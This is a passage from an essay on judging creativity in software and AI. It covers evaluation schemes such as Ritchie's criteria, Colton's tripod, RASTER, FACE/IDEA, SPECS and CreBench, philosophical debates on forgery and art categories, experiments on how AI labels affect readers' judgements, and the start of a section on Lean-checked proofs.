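| Average value of the new poems | sum of values in *R* − *I* ÷ *n*(*R* − *I*) | 3.0 ÷ 8 = 0.375 |

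The program meets a criterion if its result is above a threshold the evaluator chooses. With a threshold of 0.45, this program passes on average value but fails when the evaluator leaves out the two copies.

Jordanous's thesis warns that someone could adjust the thresholds and weights in Ritchie's criteria to make a particular system score well. Some of the criteria also conflict, since one favours good poems that are typical and another favours good poems that are atypical. Ritchie called the list a first draft and did not claim that a creative program must meet every criterion. He and his colleagues later decided not to use it on their own joke-writing program because it was "insufficiently subtle for making fine comparisons of creativity".

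The scheme also fails to exclude the process completely. An evaluator couldn't tell that two of the ten limericks were copies just by reading them. The evaluator has to know which examples the developer used, and a system's sources are part of its process. Checking 20 limericks is easy, but a large language model learns from trillions of words, and its users can rarely find out whether a particular poem was among them.

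### Skill, appreciation and imagination

In *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, Colton reports three reasons Ritchie gave for leaving out the process. First, we usually judge people's creativity by what they produce, so it seems fair to treat software the same way. Second, we can't reliably observe the process behind a work. Third, a new method of painting is itself an invention, so we can judge it as another product. The second reason is weaker for software than for people, because a developer can record what a program does. Jordanous notes in *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity* that Ritchie later accepted that a system's mechanisms can matter in more theoretical research.

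Colton replied that output alone was not enough to judge creative software by, at least in visual art, and that the software must also appear skilful, appreciative and imaginative. He argued that a painter without skill would never produce anything, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would only imitate other people. He called the three qualities a tripod because all three are necessary.

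AARON, a program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, painted skilfully and invented its own scenes. But Cohen looked through its pictures each morning and decided which to keep. AARON could not assess which ones were good, so Colton would not call it creative. He was willing to use the word for NEvAr, a program that evolves abstract images, because it could score its own work.

Colton's mathematical program, HR, started with only the ability to multiply and within ten minutes found that odd refactorable numbers are always perfect squares. A refactorable number is divisible by the number of its divisors. Nine, for instance, has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3. Divisors come in pairs, such as 3 and 5 for 15, unless the number is a square and one divisor pairs with itself, so only squares have an odd number of divisors. An odd number can't be divisible by an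 even one, so an odd refactorable number must have an odd number of divisors and therefore be a square. Colton remarked that we might call a child imaginative for finding this.

This example does little to show that evaluators need to look at the process, because Colton's evidence of HR's imagination is what the program found. AARON is a better example, because a visitor to an exhibition could not have told from the pictures whether AARON or Cohen had chosen them.

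### Ventura's ridiculous artist

Colton wrote that if people perceive all three qualities in a program, they should consider it creative. But a developer can describe almost any program as imaginative. Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, tested Ritchie's criteria and Colton's qualities together on an imaginary program called RASTER, short for Ridiculous Artist Supporting Thought Experiment Realization. It makes black-and-white pictures of 450 by 350 pixels:

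1. It makes each pixel black or white at random.
2. It takes a random picture from the web and converts it to black and white.
3. It measures how much the two pictures differ.
4. If they are close enough, it outputs the random one. Otherwise it starts again.

Ventura rates the pictures only by how recognisable they are, uses that rating for both typicality and value, and gives RASTER no inspiring set. This makes most of Ritchie's criteria redundant or meaningless, leaving only the average value, the share of highly valued pictures and the share not copied from the inspiring set. If RASTER accepts only very close matches, it gets full marks on all three. It also has Colton's qualities to some extent, since it searches freely, assesses what it finds and outputs only recognisable pictures. Ventura nevertheless says that RASTER is definitely not creative.

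The full marks for novelty are the oddest part of this result, because a perfect match reproduces somebody's picture, and an ordinary judge who found the original would call RASTER's version a copy. Ventura argues that the web is not an inspiring set because RASTER doesn't use it to guide the search, and adds that one could require a minimum difference.

RASTER would also never finish, because there are 2¹⁵⁷⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁴¹², possible pictures of that size. Ventura therefore describes a faster program, iRASTER, which makes new pictures by combining and altering a set of examples. It meets six of the seven criteria that apply to it, failing only the one for reproducing its examples. Ventura is less sure that iRASTER is uncreative.

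Ventura suggests requiring success on a variety of criteria. Ventura also suggests measuring efficiency by dividing the number of finished works by the total number finished and discarded. The chatbot that produced one good elegy in forty attempts would score 1/40. Calculating this score requires a count of the discarded works, so Ventura's repair to an output-based scheme depends on evidence of process. Efficiency is also a doubtful measure of creativity. A novelist who throws away 39 openings and can recognise the good one may well be more creative than one who keeps the first.

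### Objections to Turing-style tests

Some researchers avoid defining creativity and ask only whether people can tell a program's work from a person's. Pease and Colton object in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity* that creativity depends on originality, which is nearly the opposite of imitation. For example, male bowerbirds decorate the ground in front of their bowers to attract females. People could probably tell a bird's arrangement from a human's, but that would be no reason to call the bird less creative. Imitation tests also encourage pastiche and superficial tricks, such as adding a random wobble to a line to make it look hand-drawn.

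Pease and Colton also think that judges may need to know who made a work. They cite a poetry reviewer who would find a certain poem about childbirth rather mediocre if a mother had written it, but insightful if a man had. This is a reasonable way to judge the poet, since a man would have had to imagine more. It is less clear that the poem itself would be better if a man had written it, and blind reviewing exists partly to prevent such judgements.

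Most artistic versions of Turing's test leave out the judge's questions. Pease and Colton suggest asking a program to draw something warm, or to show its best painting and explain why it is good. In 2011, no program came close to passing such a test, so they thought it too hard to be useful for measuring gradual progress. Chatbots that make images will now attempt all of these requests, so the objection about difficulty is out of date, though the objection about imitation still applies.

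### FACE and IDEA

Pease and Colton proposed two models instead. FACE stands for framing, aesthetic, concept and expression, and it classifies what the software creates. For each of the four, a program can produce either a single item or a method for making such items. The limerick program could in principle do any of the following:

| | One item | A method |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | a note explaining a limerick | a way to write such notes |
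| Aesthetic | a rule for scoring limericks | a way to invent scoring rules |
| Concept | the idea of a limerick that also makes sense backwards | a way to invent such ideas |
| Expression | one limerick of that kind | a way to write more of them |

An evaluator might rate a program more highly if it invents its own scoring rule than if it uses one its developer supplied. Pease and Colton also suggest counting a program's creative acts, but this would be a poor score by itself. An act can be as small as a brush stroke or a note, so a program could earn a high count just by performing many small acts.

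IDEA, named after a cycle of iterative development, execution and appreciation, measures the effect on an audience. Each person reports a change in well-being, *w*, from −1 to 1. Popularity is the average of (1 + *w*)/2, and divisiveness is the average distance of *w* from its mean. Suppose four people read two poems. The first poem delights two of them (*w* = 1) and appals the other two (*w* = −1), while the second leaves all four unmoved (*w* = 0). Both poems have a popularity of 0.5, but the first has a divisiveness of 1 and the second 0.

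The audience also rates, from 0 to 1, how much effort it took to appreciate the work. Pease and Colton call a work "opinion splitting" if it divides people without making them think hard. If the readers of the divisive poem report an average effort of 0.2, its opinion-splitting score is (1 + 1 − 0.2)/2, or 0.9. These formulas assume an ideal audience that knows how the software was developed, which real audiences seldom do.

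### Software that explains itself

*On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, a later paper by Colton, Cook and colleagues, is about what real audiences lack. It adapts Searle's Chinese room by asking whether people outside would perceive the computer in the room as creative, instead of whether it has a mind. The people outside receive finished poems and learn nothing about how the computer made them. When a human poet gives no explanation, readers often invent a flattering story, perhaps that the poet wrote in a Paris garret. Most people know too little about programs to do the same for a computer, so they notice only that there is no person to connect with. Colton and colleagues call this the *humanity gap*.

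They suggest that software should account for its work, first by titling it, then by writing commentaries and stories about it, and eventually by discussing it with people. They also suggest that we stop treating computer-made works as the same kind of thing as human ones. They argue that two poems with exactly the same letters are different things if a person wrote one and a computer the other, just as a teardrop and a drop of acid look alike but affect people very differently.

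Colton tried out the first suggestion with his program The Painting Fool at a Paris exhibition in 2013. The program read newspaper articles and set its mood by the tone of the last ten. The mood determined how it painted its sitters, and it printed a commentary explaining the choice and assessing whether the portrait had turned out as planned. In its worst mood, it sometimes sent sitters away without a portrait and quoted a depressing phrase from an article as the reason.

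This commentary is useful evidence because the program based it on records of what it had read. An evaluator could check it by supplying cheerful articles and seeing whether the mood improved. But Colton and colleagues allow software's accounts of its work to include fiction. An invented history might close the humanity gap just as well as a true one, but it would be useless for scoring the process.

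### Jordanous's three steps

Jordanous's procedure, SPECS (Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems), lets evaluators decide what to score but makes them state it. Jordanous's thesis describes three steps:

1. Define creativity, both in general and for the kind of work in question.
2. Turn the definition into standards that a system can meet or miss.
3. Test the system against each standard and report the results.

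For the general definition, Jordanous offers 14 components drawn from a statistical analysis of the words researchers use when writing about creativity. They include originality and value, but also persistence, independence and social interaction. Jordanous used them to compare three programs that improvise music. Judges rated each program on every component, and the more important components counted for more.

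The weights can decide which program wins. Suppose program A scores 8 out of 10 for originality and 3 for responding to other musicians, while program B scores 5 and 7. An evaluator of solo composition might give originality 80% of the weight, and A would win by 7.0 to 5.4. An evaluator of band playing might give originality only 30%, and B would win by 6.4 to 4.5.

SPECS leaves open whether process matters, so the answer can differ between fields. Jordanous found, for example, that people often consider the process of improvisation more relevant to creativity than the end result. An evaluator could still choose a definition that favours a particular program, but readers would see that choice and could object to it, which is an improvement on a threshold hidden in a formula.

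### Recent attempts to score creativity

In *CreBench*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the process directly. They gave 512 secondary-school students practical design problems, such as getting cargo across a river, and collected their written ideas, logs of their work and finished drawings. AI systems supplied further solutions. Three experts each rated about 2,200 solutions on 12 indicators, of which two concerned the idea, five the process and five the product. The process indicators included how well a student had prepared, how widely they had explored and whether they had revised. The experts' ratings agreed fairly well, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect.

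The researchers then trained a model, CreExpert, on half of the data and tested it on the rest. The table shows how closely the ratings from CreExpert and some other models correlated with the experts' ratings.

| Model | Idea | Process | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreExpert | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| The same model before this training | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4V | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

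GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-Vision date from 2023, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do. CreExpert did worst on the finished drawings, which is striking because one might expect them to be the easiest to judge. Xue and colleagues suggest that it did well on ideas because these were mostly in words.

The study shows that experts can score a process with reasonable agreement and that a model can learn to imitate their scores. It is less clear how much the scores measure beyond the product. One process indicator, elaboration, includes attention to detail in the final drawing, so an expert could rate it partly from the product.

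*Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (Yang and Tuzhilin, 2026) goes back to scoring products. Its formula is *C* = *N*ᵅ × *V*ᵝ × *S*ᵞ, where *N* is newness, *V* is value, *S* is surprise, and the exponents reflect how much each matters in a given field. Because the formula multiplies the three, a product that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. A keyboard with its letters in a new order may be new and useful, but it surprises nobody, so it scores zero, whereas adding the three would give it some credit.

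Yang and Tuzhilin tested the formula on 639 chess moves, which they had classified as creative or not based on experts' comments. They used a chess engine to value each move, and surprise depended on how much the move differed from what players usually did in that position. Given one creative and one uncreative move picked at random, the formula ranks the creative one higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They call this satisfactory and point out that a model for a difficult medical prediction scored only 60%. But we can't learn much about whether the formula captures creativity in chess from the difficulty of another task.

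For paintings, Yang and Tuzhilin used the highest auction price as the measure of value. If experts discovered that a Picasso was a forgery, its price would collapse and its creativity score would fall too. A formula meant to score the product alone would then score the same picture differently because of who painted it.

*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) instead proposes ten requirements for a creative machine, drawn from a theory of design. Most of them describe a cycle in which the machine represents its surroundings, notices that something is wrong or missing, changes something, observes the consequences, learns from them and reconsiders what to pay attention to. The limerick program would come closer to meeting them if it noticed that its audience was tired of puns, tried something else and checked whether people laughed. The paper does not treat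 the list as a pass-or-fail checklist, and it leaves measuring each requirement to future work.

The requirements seem to describe responsible design better than creativity in general. A poet who kept every poem in a drawer would never observe their effect on readers. The inventor of a new instrument of torture would presumably fail the two requirements about ethical values and living well with people, but Pearson and colleagues count such inventions as creative, though malevolent.

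### Does creativity require an intention?

Some philosophers argue that none of these scores could show that a machine is creative, because creativity requires conscious intention. Pearson and colleagues call this requirement the *Intentional Agency Condition*. Its defenders point out that a tree may grow an elegant canopy without being creative, and that "This sunset is creative" sounds like nonsense. They say this is because calling someone creative is a form of praise, and we should praise people only for what they are responsible for. On this view, people who call an AI system creative have either forgotten to ask whether it intended anything or imagined that it did.

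Pearson and colleagues reply that several experts call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has conscious intentions, so they can't all be imagining that it has them. Human artists also often work without a clear idea of what they are making. The phrase "creative AI" has also become much more common in books and news reports. This increase is weak evidence, as Pearson and colleagues partly admit, because some of the writers using the phrase may be denying that AI is creative. Common usage can also be wrong, as when people say that the sun rises.

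Their best argument is that a success can be unintended without being an accident. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan compares a generative network to a guitar tuned to an open chord, which sounds harmonious no matter who strums it. Pearson and colleagues treat creativity as a repeatable ability, so they add that one good result is not enough. A stated intention or a sensible explanation afterwards is good evidence of that ability, but neither is necessary.

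This account deals well with Gaut's spilled paint, because the person who knocked it over probably couldn't make another beautiful picture that way, but it deals less well with praise. Pearson and colleagues observe that people seem to be praising AI when they call it creative. But we also praise a racehorse for its speed without holding it responsible for being fast. Software can deserve to be called creative if the word is praise of that kind, but if it is more like the praise that comes with a prize, responsibility matters and the defenders of the condition have a reasonable case.

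People who think creativity requires a conscious intention could not settle whether a system is creative by scoring its outputs or logs, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in software. Those who require only an ability could use outputs, logs and explanations. They could easily dismiss RASTER, which would never finish its first picture. iRASTER would be harder to dismiss, because it varies its examples and keeps what passes a test, much as evolution does. Pearson and colleagues say people call evolution creative because of its long record of new forms.

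## Does it matter to a work of art how it was made?

Software can make a beautiful picture whether or not anyone calls the software creative. Whether learning how a picture was made should change what people think of it is a separate question. Philosophers argued about this long before software could draw, mostly by discussing forgeries, because a good enough forgery looks the same after it is exposed as it did before.

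### The perfect forgery

In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which an expert on Dutch painting called "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". Han van Meegeren, whose own work the critics had dismissed, had painted it. According to *Artistic Crimes* (Dutton, 1979), no expert detected the forgery. One of his fakes had reached Hermann Göring's collection, and after the war a Dutch court tried van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He confessed to forgery at the trial, and some critics refused to believe him.

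The philosopher Alfred Lessing argued that van Meegeren's confession gave nobody a reason to think the painting less beautiful. In a passage quoted on the blog The Art and Culture Zone (2017), he called genuineness "another non-aesthetic standard of judgement", like biography and the history of art. Lessing could still explain why museums care whether a picture is genuine. Vermeer developed a new way of painting in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren borrowed it in the twentieth, so Vermeer matters more to the history of art. The writer Arthur Koestler thought that a collector who pays a fortune for a Picasso drawing, but has no interest in a copy she can't tell from it, is either confused or a snob.

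Dutton thought this left out much of what people admire. He imagines Smith, who is enraptured by a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études* until a friend tells him that the pianist played them at practice speed and an engineer speeded them up. The sound is the same, but Smith had been admiring the pianist's ability to play that fast, which the recording doesn't show. Dutton argues that every work of art is a performance, including paintings and poems, because it is something a person did within certain limits. A fifteenth-century Italian who painted the Virgin Mary, for example, had to give her a red robe and a blue cloak. A viewer who doesn't know this rule can see that the colours go well together, but not that making them do so was a problem the painter had to solve.

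On this account, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement. Van Meegeren's achievement was considerable, but it was different in kind from Vermeer's. A wrong name alone may do little harm. Dutton thinks that some decent stanzas attributed to Keats would need no radical reappraisal if Shelley turned out to have written them. But a pianist who announces an improvisation and then plays a carefully prepared piece misrepresents his achievement, even though every note is his own.

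Dutton makes a good case that achievement is one of the things people value in art. He also makes the stronger claim that anyone who ignores forgery attacks "the very idea of art itself". Lessing could easily have resisted this claim by agreeing that Smith was right to stop admiring the pianist and asking why Smith should also stop enjoying the music. Dutton replies that nobody, except perhaps infants, hears mere pretty sounds. That seems exaggerated, since plenty of people enjoy songs on the radio with no idea how hard they were to perform.

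A forgery can also distort how people see genuine works. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* argues that an undetected forgery may do harm well beyond the forged work, and van Meegeren's career is a good example. According to Dutton, his first fake Vermeer was plausible but already had some of his own mannerisms, most obviously in the faces. Once experts had accepted it, they used it to help authenticate the next one, which could stray a little further from Vermeer. Some of the later fakes are so bad that Dutton wonders how they fooled anybody. Even Lessing could accept this as a reason for accurate labels, because it concerns how well people see other pictures.

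### Categories and identical canvases

Lessing's argument assumes that a picture's visible qualities stay the same whatever one learns about it. Walton (1970), in *Categories of Art*, argued that those qualities depend partly on what kind of thing the picture is. A marble bust, for example, is white and stops at the chest, but viewers don't see it as a portrait of a very pale man cut in half. Those features are standard for busts, so viewers ignore them and attend to what varies between busts, such as the set of the mouth.

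Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*. Their surfaces stick out from the wall like relief maps, some in jagged peaks and some in rolling hills. Members of this society would notice at once that Picasso's version is flat. Walton imagines they would find it "cold, stark, lifeless, or serene and restful", whereas we find it violent and dynamic (quoted in Futility Closet, *Modes of Expression*, 2020).

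We would say that people who didn't see *Guernica* as a painting were seeing it wrongly, because Picasso meant to make a painting and lived in a society that had paintings. Walton thinks such facts help determine which category is correct for a work, along with how well the work fits the category and how good it looks when seen that way. How a work came about therefore affects which qualities it really has. But Ransom points out in *Waltonian Perceptualism* that a viewer doesn't have to know the history. Someone who grew up around paintings can see *Guernica* correctly without having heard of Picasso.

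The philosopher Arthur Danto preferred examples in which the difference between two objects can't be seen. In *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace*, he compares a square of primed canvas that an artist exhibits as a painting with an identical square on which someone is going to paint an Annunciation. A critic can complain that the exhibited canvas is empty, but the same complaint about the other would be misplaced, because nobody has started painting it yet.

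In a later book with the same title, Danto described an exhibition of identical red squares. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed it and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is a Moscow landscape called *Red Square*, and another is just a thing that somebody painted red. Danto thought the works differed in what they were about, and that the red thing was not a work at all because it wasn't about anything.

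### Two identical herons

Suppose a woman spends a month on a pencil drawing of a heron, and the detail is so fine that people take it for a photograph. An image generator then happens to produce a picture that looks exactly the same.

For Lessing, the two herons are equally good as pictures, but Dutton would want to know what each represents as an achievement. The generated heron might reflect well on the engineers or on whoever wrote the prompt, but it is not evidence of anyone's skill at drawing. Selling it as a drawing, rather than as a generated image, would be a kind of forgery. Dutton expected technology to keep changing what people count as an achievement, and he did not object to speeded-up piano recordings if the record company credited the engineer. He might still have thought the generated heron was too easy to make. A note in his paper records Walton's remark that if God made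 the Grand Canyon, it is hardly an achievement, because an all-powerful being would have found it "too easy to be impressive".

On Walton's view, the two herons might even differ in how delicate they are. Such fine detail is rare in pencil drawings, so the feathers are astonishing if the heron is seen as a drawing. Among generated images it is standard, so a viewer might hardly notice the feathers and be struck instead by the dull composition. Walton counts only categories that people can recognise by looking, and each heron looks as if it could belong to either, so we need historical facts to decide which is correct. This is easy for the drawing but harder for the generated picture, because it's unclear whose intentions count and the category is only a few years old.

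Danto would care less about the month of work than about what somebody meant by the picture. An artist could make the generated heron a work of art by exhibiting it as a comment on vanishing wetlands, while an identical file that nobody had opened would be more like the blank canvas.

### When readers don't know who wrote it

Philosophers argue about what people should think of such pictures, while psychologists and computer scientists have measured what people do think. Many of these researchers began by asking for judgments without telling people who or what had made each picture.

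In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that people could not tell ChatGPT's poems from those of famous poets. They chose five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and asked ChatGPT-3.5 for poems in the style of each. They used the first five it produced for each poet, without selecting for quality. According to PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry*, the first experiment had 1,634 participants. Each read five poems by one of the poets and five imitations, and they did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. In a second experiment, readers who did not know who had written the poems tended to prefer ChatGPT's.

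Davis (2024), a computer scientist, was appalled by ChatGPT's poems, and points out in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that they were not really indistinguishable from the human ones. Nearly all of ChatGPT's had a regular beat, and most used four-line stanzas with the simplest rhyme schemes. A rule based only on verse form sorted about 88% of the poems correctly. The participants apparently didn't know what to look for. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less, and they often complained that the human poems made no sense. Porter and Machery suggest participants preferred ChatGPT's poems because these were easier to understand. Davis agrees, and thinks such a preference may be perfectly reasonable.

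Better-read people have also done badly in blind tests. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students poems without the poets' names, and one of them called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst he had ever read. Hiding the names kept the students from praising Hopkins for his reputation, but it did not make them good judges.

As with the copied limericks, a reader who isn't told who wrote a poem might not notice that some of it was borrowed. One of ChatGPT's Chaucer imitations was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one of its Dickinson imitations began with a whole stanza by Dickinson.

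Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Three AI models and writers from leading American graduate programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Then 28 of the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. In one version of the test, the models worked from the same instructions as the writers. In the other, which covered 30 of the authors, the researchers first trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The table shows roughly how often readers chose the AI passage.

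| Readers | Judging | Models with instructions only | ChatGPT trained on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Quality | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report these results as odds ratios, which make the preferences sound stronger than they were. Trained writers judging style preferred the specially trained ChatGPT 74% of the time, or about 2.85 wins for every loss. The reported odds ratio is 8.16, which could be misread as eight wins for every loss. It is larger because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage (74 to 26) by the odds of choosing the human one (26 to 74), which squares the 2.85. The percentages for the models given only instructions were calculated by working backwards from their odds ratios in the same way.

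Of the large reversals, the one in the trained writers' opinion of quality matters most but is the least certain. Allowing for sampling error, their 58% could be from about 52% to 63%. Still, ChatGPT's extra training had clearly removed whatever had made them dislike the AI passages so much. Clichés seem to have been part of it. A program for detecting AI writing recognised 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, but 3% of those from the specially trained ChatGPT.

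None of these readers could have told from a passage that the model behind it had been trained on everything Atwood had published. That fact matters more to someone who admires the imitation as a feat than to someone who asks only which passage reads better, although the human writers were imitating her too. A 450-word passage is also too short to show whether a writer can keep a plot coherent.

The results for pictures are similar. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* found that viewers could not reliably tell AI-generated images from human ones and liked the AI-generated ones more. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. Perhaps believing in a human artist makes people like a picture more, or perhaps they like the picture first and then assume that only a person could have made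 it. To find out which, an experimenter has to control what viewers believe about who made the picture.

### When a label names the maker

In Porter and Machery's second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including rhythm and originality. The researchers told a third of them that an AI had written the poems, told another third that people had, and told the rest nothing. All three groups read a mixture of AI and human poems. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare* reports that those who believed they were reading human poems gave higher ratings than those who believed they were reading AI poems, regardless of who had written them.

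Researchers have run many such experiments on pictures. De Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), combined the results of experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. It compared responses to pictures labelled as AI-made with responses to pictures labelled as human-made or not labelled.

| Kind of response | Studies | Separate results | Average effect of an AI label |
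|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 6 | 16 | Small and negative |
| Emotion and value | 27 | 94 | Small and negative |
| Knowledge and meaning | 26 | 49 | Moderate and negative |

The size of the effect depended on the viewers' age and the style of the art, among other things, and much of the variation between studies remained unexplained. De Rooij concludes that the bias is probably not a fixed feature of how people respond to AI art. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest that earlier findings conflicted partly because some experimenters had people compare human and AI works and others did not.

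Some people seem to ignore AI labels. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) describes four experiments in which people reported less awe at a piece of music or a painting when it had an AI label. In one experiment, an AI had made both paintings that people compared. The whole difference came from participants who strongly believed that creativity belongs to humans.

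AI judges appear to share the prejudice, if it is one. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) tested people and AI models using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells the same trivial story in 99 ways. Compared with an AI label, a human label raised people's preference for a passage by 13.7 percentage points and the models' preference by 34.3 points. The same feature of a passage could earn praise under one label and criticism under the other. Developers who have a model mark creative work to avoid human prejudice should therefore hide the labels from the model too.

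In 2004 Kruger and colleagues showed people several works, including two paintings, and varied how much time and effort they said each had taken. *From Product to Producer* (Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who believed a work had taken more effort thought it better and more valuable, and liked it more.

Effort is often a sensible guide to quality, since a carpenter who hurries is more likely to leave a loose joint, but it is a poor guide when people work fast because they are skilled. In 1878 the painter James Whistler sued the critic John Ruskin for libel, and Ruskin's lawyer asked him whether he charged two hundred guineas for two days' work. Whistler answered that he charged it for the knowledge of a lifetime.

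### When people watch the making

Pennanen and colleagues tested whether people find a robot's drawings more creative when they see more of how it makes them. They told 60 people, mostly from two Finnish universities, that robots had drawn a set of still lifes without human help. The drawings showed toy animals with artificial plants and fruit.

Each person first rated two finished drawings, then two more, each shown with a video of its lines appearing. The researchers had filmed from below a transparent table, so the robot was out of sight. Finally, they moved aside a folding screen to reveal two robots, a simple plotter and a robotic arm, which drew the last two pictures live, apparently using a camera to view objects on a table.

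On a scale from 0 to 100, the average creativity rating was 48.3 for the finished drawings alone, 52.8 with the video and 58.5 with the robot in view. The ratings did not differ significantly according to which robot was drawing.

A human artist had made all the drawings for the researchers, and the robots replayed them from a script. Aalto University's *Is AI truly creative* explains that robots that made up their own drawings would have introduced too much variation. Hardly any participants realized the drawings were scripted. The arm paused noticeably between commands, and some participants thought it was thinking.

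Each person rated different drawings at each stage, but the researchers varied the order of the drawings between people, so better drawings can't explain the rise. Everyone saw the finished drawings first and the robots last, and spent longer looking each time, so they may have warmed to the drawings or the task. The researchers also asked them to rate "what you observe", so people watching a robot may well have been rating the robot. Ratings varied a good deal between people, with a standard deviation of about 20 points at each stage, twice the average rise.

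Seeing a robot may affect people more than reading about one. In an earlier experiment by Moruzzi, which Pennanen and colleagues describe, 161 people read about imaginary artists, some of which were software with a robot arm. They rated the robot as slightly *less* creative than software without a body, though the difference could have been due to chance.

### Bias or relevant information?

All these experiments show that people's beliefs about how a work was made affect how they judge it. Those beliefs may bias them, or may give them information that a good judge would use.

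The clearest sign of bias would be a label that changed people's opinion of something that doesn't depend on who made the work, such as how bright its colours are. De Rooij's analysis may have found this. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep* reports that the bias extends to viewers' perception of colour and brightness, but the effect on perception was small and only six studies measured it.

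In the Queneau experiment, the same feature could earn either praise or criticism. This also looks like strong evidence of bias, but Walton's argument would lead us to expect something similar even without bias. *Guernica* is equally flat for everyone, but its flatness is striking in one society and unremarkable in the other. Similarly, a reader might take a repeated phrase for a joke if a person wrote it and for a malfunction if a machine did. If the label is true, the reader could be right to use it in interpreting the phrase.

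The people who felt less awe because they thought creativity belongs to humans may not have been biased either. A vegetarian may enjoy a soup until she learns that it contains beef stock, while her friends who eat meat go on enjoying it. The news matters to her because of what she believes, and it would be odd to say that it had biased her sense of taste.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that people use the label as information. In De Rooij's analysis, AI labels affected judgements involving knowledge and meaning more than they affected perception or liking, as one would expect if viewers were using the label to work out what a picture meant. But prejudice could also explain this pattern, since it may affect people's answers more when a question is vague.

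Originality is the best example of a quality that depends on where a work came from. A reader who admired the originality of ChatGPT's Dickinson imitation was partly admiring Dickinson, and could correct the mistake only by learning where the poem came from. The poem's origin seems much less relevant to its rhythm.

In the robot study, people perceived more creativity when they saw more of the robot, even though it was creating nothing. This may partly reflect bias, but people were also responding to a false story. If a robot really had looked at a toy animal and decided which lines to leave out, watching it work would have been some evidence of creativity. The experts who praised *Emmaus* also had false information. The rise in perceived creativity from the finished drawings to the videos is harder to defend on these grounds, because people already believed that robots had made the drawings,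 and the videos added little except the order of the lines.

A better experiment would show some people a robot that was copying and others a robot that was composing its own drawings, without telling them which kind they were watching. If people can use what they see as evidence, they should rate the composing robot higher. If watching raised the ratings of both robots equally, people would seem to be responding to their enjoyment of the performance. Pennanen and colleagues recommend repeating their study with real AI systems and no deception.

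Even that experiment would show only how people's opinions change, not whether they *should* change. Suppose the spectators at one marathon learn that the winner took a bus for part of the way, and the spectators at another learn that the winner is a foreigner. If both crowds' admiration fell by the same amount, a psychologist who measured it before and after the news would get the same result at both races. We can tell that only the second crowd was prejudiced because we know that a marathon is a test of running, which the psychologist's measurements don't show.

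People have never settled what a picture should be judged on. If viewers are supposed to rate how it looks, any effect of the label is a distortion. If they are supposed to rate what somebody achieved, they need to know how the picture was made. Most of the experiments used words such as "creative" or "beautiful" and left people to decide which of the two they were rating.

Researchers could separate the questions better. A visitor who learns that her favourite picture of a heron came from an image generator might say that it is as beautiful as ever but no longer impresses her, and both Lessing and Dutton could accept that. If she says that the feathers have lost their delicacy, Walton might defend her. But she would be wrong to say that the lines look thicker than they did a minute ago.

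## Is a proof that nobody understands enough for mathematics?

Mathematicians start with an easier question than art critics do, because a proof is supposed to show that a theorem is true, and a computer can now check whether it does, even if no person has read it. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems with proofs that hardly anyone could follow. Many mathematicians were unhappy about this, although few doubted the theorems.

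### What Lean checks

A proof written for people skips the obvious steps, but a formal proof has to include all of them. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first defines a number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. She then writes the two even numbers as *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*, and offers *a* + *b* as the *k* for their sum. Lean confirms from the rules of addition that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) equals (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*). If she had offered *a* × *b*, Lean would have rejected the proof.

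Lean turns longer proofs into many small steps. A program inside it, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Authors can build on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of definitions and theorems that human experts have vetted.

Anyone who hears that a theorem has a Lean proof still needs to know what the check covered. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, recommends asking four questions in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

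1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean gets through all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that exact statement, or has somebody changed a definition along the way?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

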